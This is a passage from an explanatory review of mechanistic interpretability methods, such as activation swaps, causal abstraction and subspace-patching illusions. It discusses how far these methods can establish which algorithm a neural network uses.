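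### Swapping a partial sum

Suppose a network adds three numbers x, y and z, each from 0 to 9. An experimenter hypothesizes that it first computes x + y at some internal location L and then adds z. To test this, the experimenter runs the network on (4, 5, 6) and records the vector at L, which should represent 9. The experimenter then runs the network on (1, 2, 3) but replaces the vector at L with the recorded one. If the hypothesis is right, the answer changes from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12.

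One such swap proves little, because the answer would also be 12 if L held y + z (1 + 11). Taking the vector from (4, 5, 9) would separate the two hypotheses, since the original hypothesis predicts 12 and the alternative predicts 15. The algorithm describes the network exactly only if the prediction holds for all million pairs of inputs. In larger tasks, researchers test a sample of pairs and report the share of swaps that gave the predicted answer.

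*Causal Abstraction* (2023) extends the method to nested swaps, in which the replacement vector itself comes from an edited run.

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small, a 12-layer transformer, until it could perfectly add three numbers x, y and z, each from 1 to 10. Up to layer 4, they could swap each number separately. By layer 11, they could swap only the total. In between, every hypothesis about a partial sum was right for some swaps and wrong for others. The hypothesis about x + y did best, probably because the position of y can attend to x but not to z.

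The hypothesis that the network holds the total of the three numbers correctly predicted the result of every swap in every layer, even in layers where the network had not yet added anything. In those layers, the swap carried over the information about all three numbers, and the rest of the network then added them. A perfect score is therefore uninformative if the hypothesis doesn't specify any intermediate steps.

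Partial success is also hard to interpret. Pîslar and colleagues ask whether an account that predicts the outcome of 70% of swaps is mostly right or completely misleading. The Jacobian lens swaps on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 had the same 70% success rate. Pîslar and colleagues propose letting different hypotheses cover different inputs and leaving the remaining inputs unexplained.

They applied this to 64 logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)". A network could evaluate the brackets first or convert the expression to "X or not Y". In one comparison, each of two hypotheses was perfectly accurate on fewer than half of the expressions, while a combination of the two was on 88%. If 80% accuracy was enough, however, every hypothesis covered all the expressions, whichever of the two methods it came from. With only two possible answers, many swaps succeed by luck, so 80% was too low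 a standard to tell the methods apart.

### When almost any algorithm fits

A network may spread one piece of information over many of the numbers in a vector. Researchers therefore often transform the vector into new coordinates, swap some of the coordinates, and transform it back. The transformation is usually a rotation, and they train it until the swaps give the predicted answers.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the transformation can take any reversible form, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task, under fairly mild conditions. Every input must produce a different vector in each layer, and each possible output must be reachable from some vector in each layer. The network must also have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, and the possible inputs must be countable, as texts are.

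A swap combines coordinates from two runs, and the combination may never occur in an ordinary run. An unrestricted transformation can send that combination to any vector, including one that makes the network answer 12. The transformation then works like a lookup table that already contains the sums, and the network only has to output the one it receives.

Sutter and colleagues also showed that such transformations can be learned in practice. One task was to decide whether the items were equal in both of two pairs or unequal in both. On a small, untrained network with random weights, swaps succeeded more than 80% of the time with the most flexible transformation.

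The next experiments used Pythia language models and sentences of the form "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. A flexible transformation could match this algorithm perfectly to models with random weights. It could also match the algorithm, though less accurately, to trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learned the task.

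Rotations gave more sensible results. On the model with 410 million parameters, their success rose roughly in step with the model's ability and came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained. This is a reason to prefer simple transformations, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot justify the preference formally. The rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so even they may have learned part of the answer.

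### Tens of thousands of explanations

Even without flexible transformations, a network can have many explanations that fit perfectly. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted them for networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler operations, such as

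(a or b) and not (a and b)

(a and not b) or (b and not a)

The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own, and found 85. They then labelled the neurons in each circuit with logical operations that matched their activity. Each circuit had an average of about 536 consistent labellings, giving some 45,500 explanations in total.

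They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and searching for groups of neurons that behaved under swaps exactly as the algorithms' variables should. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

The problem was worse in larger networks. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm search. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, but the effect levelled off after four operations. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

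XOR is an extreme case because it has only four possible inputs, so many different explanations can fit them all. The formula for modular addition had to match the scores of 113 candidate answers for thousands of pairs of numbers. Far fewer explanations could do that, although the dispute over the Clock and Pizza algorithms shows that more than one could.

How much it matters that an explanation is unique also depends on the question. No single neuron of this kind can compute XOR directly from the inputs, so all these explanations include an intermediate result. They differ on which steps the network takes, but in all of them it takes more than one. Méloux and colleagues discuss the view that several explanations may be acceptable if each lets people predict or control the network. They compare this with classical mechanics, which has two formulations that describe the world differently but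 make the same predictions.

### Edits that open an unused path

An edit can also change the answer in the predicted way through a path that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how this happens with two directions in a vector. The value along one direction differs between two prompts, but later layers ignore it. The value along the other can change the output, but it is the same for both prompts, so the network doesn't use it to tell them apart.

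Suppose an experimenter edits run B along a diagonal, halfway between these two directions, so that its position on the diagonal matches run A's:

| | Ignored direction | Idle direction |
|---|---|---|
| Run A | 1 | 0 |
| Run B | −1 | 0 |
| Run B after the edit | 0 | 1 |

On the diagonal, run A lies at (1 + 0)/√2 = 0.71 and run B at −0.71. Moving B up to 0.71 adds 1 to both of its numbers. Later layers respond only to the idle direction, and its change from 0 to 1 changes the output. The idle direction plays no part in ordinary runs, so this result can mislead the experimenter into thinking they have found where the network stores the difference between the prompts.

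Ignored directions are common in feed-forward blocks because these blocks usually have more units than the residual stream has numbers. In the modular addition network, for example, 512 units write to a residual stream of 128 numbers, so at least 384 independent directions among the units have no effect on anything later. A search for directions that make swaps succeed can easily return a mixture like the one above.

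Makelov and colleagues found this problem in a language model that had to work out who receives an object, as in the sentence about the mango. A direction in one feed-forward block seemed to encode the order of the names, although earlier research had found that the block contributed almost nothing to the task. The same problem affects attempts to locate facts in a model. Small changes to a block's weights can alter what the model recalls even when the fact is apparently stored elsewhere, so altering the model's recall this way doesn't show that the block stored the fact.

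They also found a direction in the residual stream that did encode the order of the names, and confirmed its role with further experiments. They argue that edits to the residual stream are less likely to mislead. This is mildly reassuring about McCoy and colleagues' role edits and the Jacobian lens swaps, since both edit the residual stream.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that Makelov and colleagues define an illusion too broadly, because even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as one. They attribute the examples found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues also argue, according to Méloux and colleagues, that the method still lets people predict and manipulate the model. That may be enough for controlling a model's behaviour,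 but it doesn't show which path the model takes when nobody edits it.

Removing a component can help show whether a model normally relies on it, because removing an unused path leaves ordinary runs unchanged. Dura and colleagues identified a set of attention heads by copying outputs from runs with written steps into runs without them. When they also switched those heads off, the model's accuracy fell, which suggests that it normally relies on them. Switching them off also disrupted several other functions, such as keeping the worked example separate from the new problem, so the heads are not used only for calculation.

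### What circuit tracing leaves out

Circuit tracing, the method behind the account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for only about a quarter of their prompts. This figure is not the share of the model's computation that the method explains, and even a satisfying account of one prompt can leave things out.

One well-tested example is enough to refute the claim that a model never takes an intermediate step, but it can't show how often the model takes one. The prompts for which researchers can't explain the model's behavior may be the ones where it works in a less orderly way.

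### Controls, new cases and proofs

Researchers can guard against these problems by testing an explanation on cases they did not use to find it. Sutter and colleagues did this with the sentences about giving, and a flexible transformation lost most of its success on names that were not in its training data. The role-filler formula passed a similar test on most of GPT-OSS's tasks.

Another safeguard is to apply the same method where it should fail. Saparov and colleagues found no merging of reachable sets when they applied their method to an untrained network, and Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix had no effect when they fitted it to numbers in random order. These controls matter most when researchers have trained a transformation to produce the result they are looking for.

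*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) proposes the stricter standard of using an explanation to prove that a network reaches a certain accuracy. Running the network on every input can always prove this, but while that takes only 12,769 runs for addition modulo 113, it is infeasible for long texts. An explanation can shorten the proof by showing that the network processes many inputs in the same way, so that one argument covers them all. If the explanation misses something important, the proof must be longer or guarantee a lower accuracy.

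"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" used explanations of how a network works to prove lower bounds on its accuracy. It tested this on small transformers trained to pick the largest of several numbers, and found that shorter proofs seemed to require a better understanding of the mechanism. The main obstacle was small errors with no apparent pattern. A proof has to allow for the worst combination of these errors, so its guarantee can become very weak even if the errors mostly cancel out in practice. This makes the approach hard to apply to a large language model.

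### Heuristics and structures nobody found

The same doubts apply to evidence that a network has no general procedure. In Llama3-8B, a neuron that Nikankin and colleagues classed as following a last-digit rule might be responding to a helix that represents the whole sum. Switching it off would lower accuracy in either case, so the removal test shows that the neuron matters but not which description is right. Just as XOR can have thousands of consistent explanations, the same neurons may fit both a collection of heuristics and a more uniform method.

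Failing to find a structure is also weak evidence that it is absent. Sutter and colleagues tested the hypothesis that their small network keeps a copy of the first item it receives. Swaps succeeded only about half the time with every transformation they tried, including the flexible one. Further experiments suggested that the network's vectors did contain the item and that the transformation had been too limited to isolate it.

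Researchers can also miss a structure because of how they pose the question, as happened when they used simple probes to look for black and white discs in Othello-GPT. Removal tests can miss a component that contributes to every ordinary run, because other components may take over its function when researchers remove it. McGrath and colleagues, cited by Makelov and colleagues, found that this could happen when they disabled one component of a language model.

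Restricting researchers to simple transformations reduces false discoveries but makes them more likely to miss information that a network stores in a complicated form. A negative result is more convincing if the same method has found the structure somewhere it was known to exist. Vafa and colleagues' search for formulas passed such a check when it recovered Newton's law from a model given the true physical quantities, so the strange laws it found for the transformer were not simply the result of a failed search.
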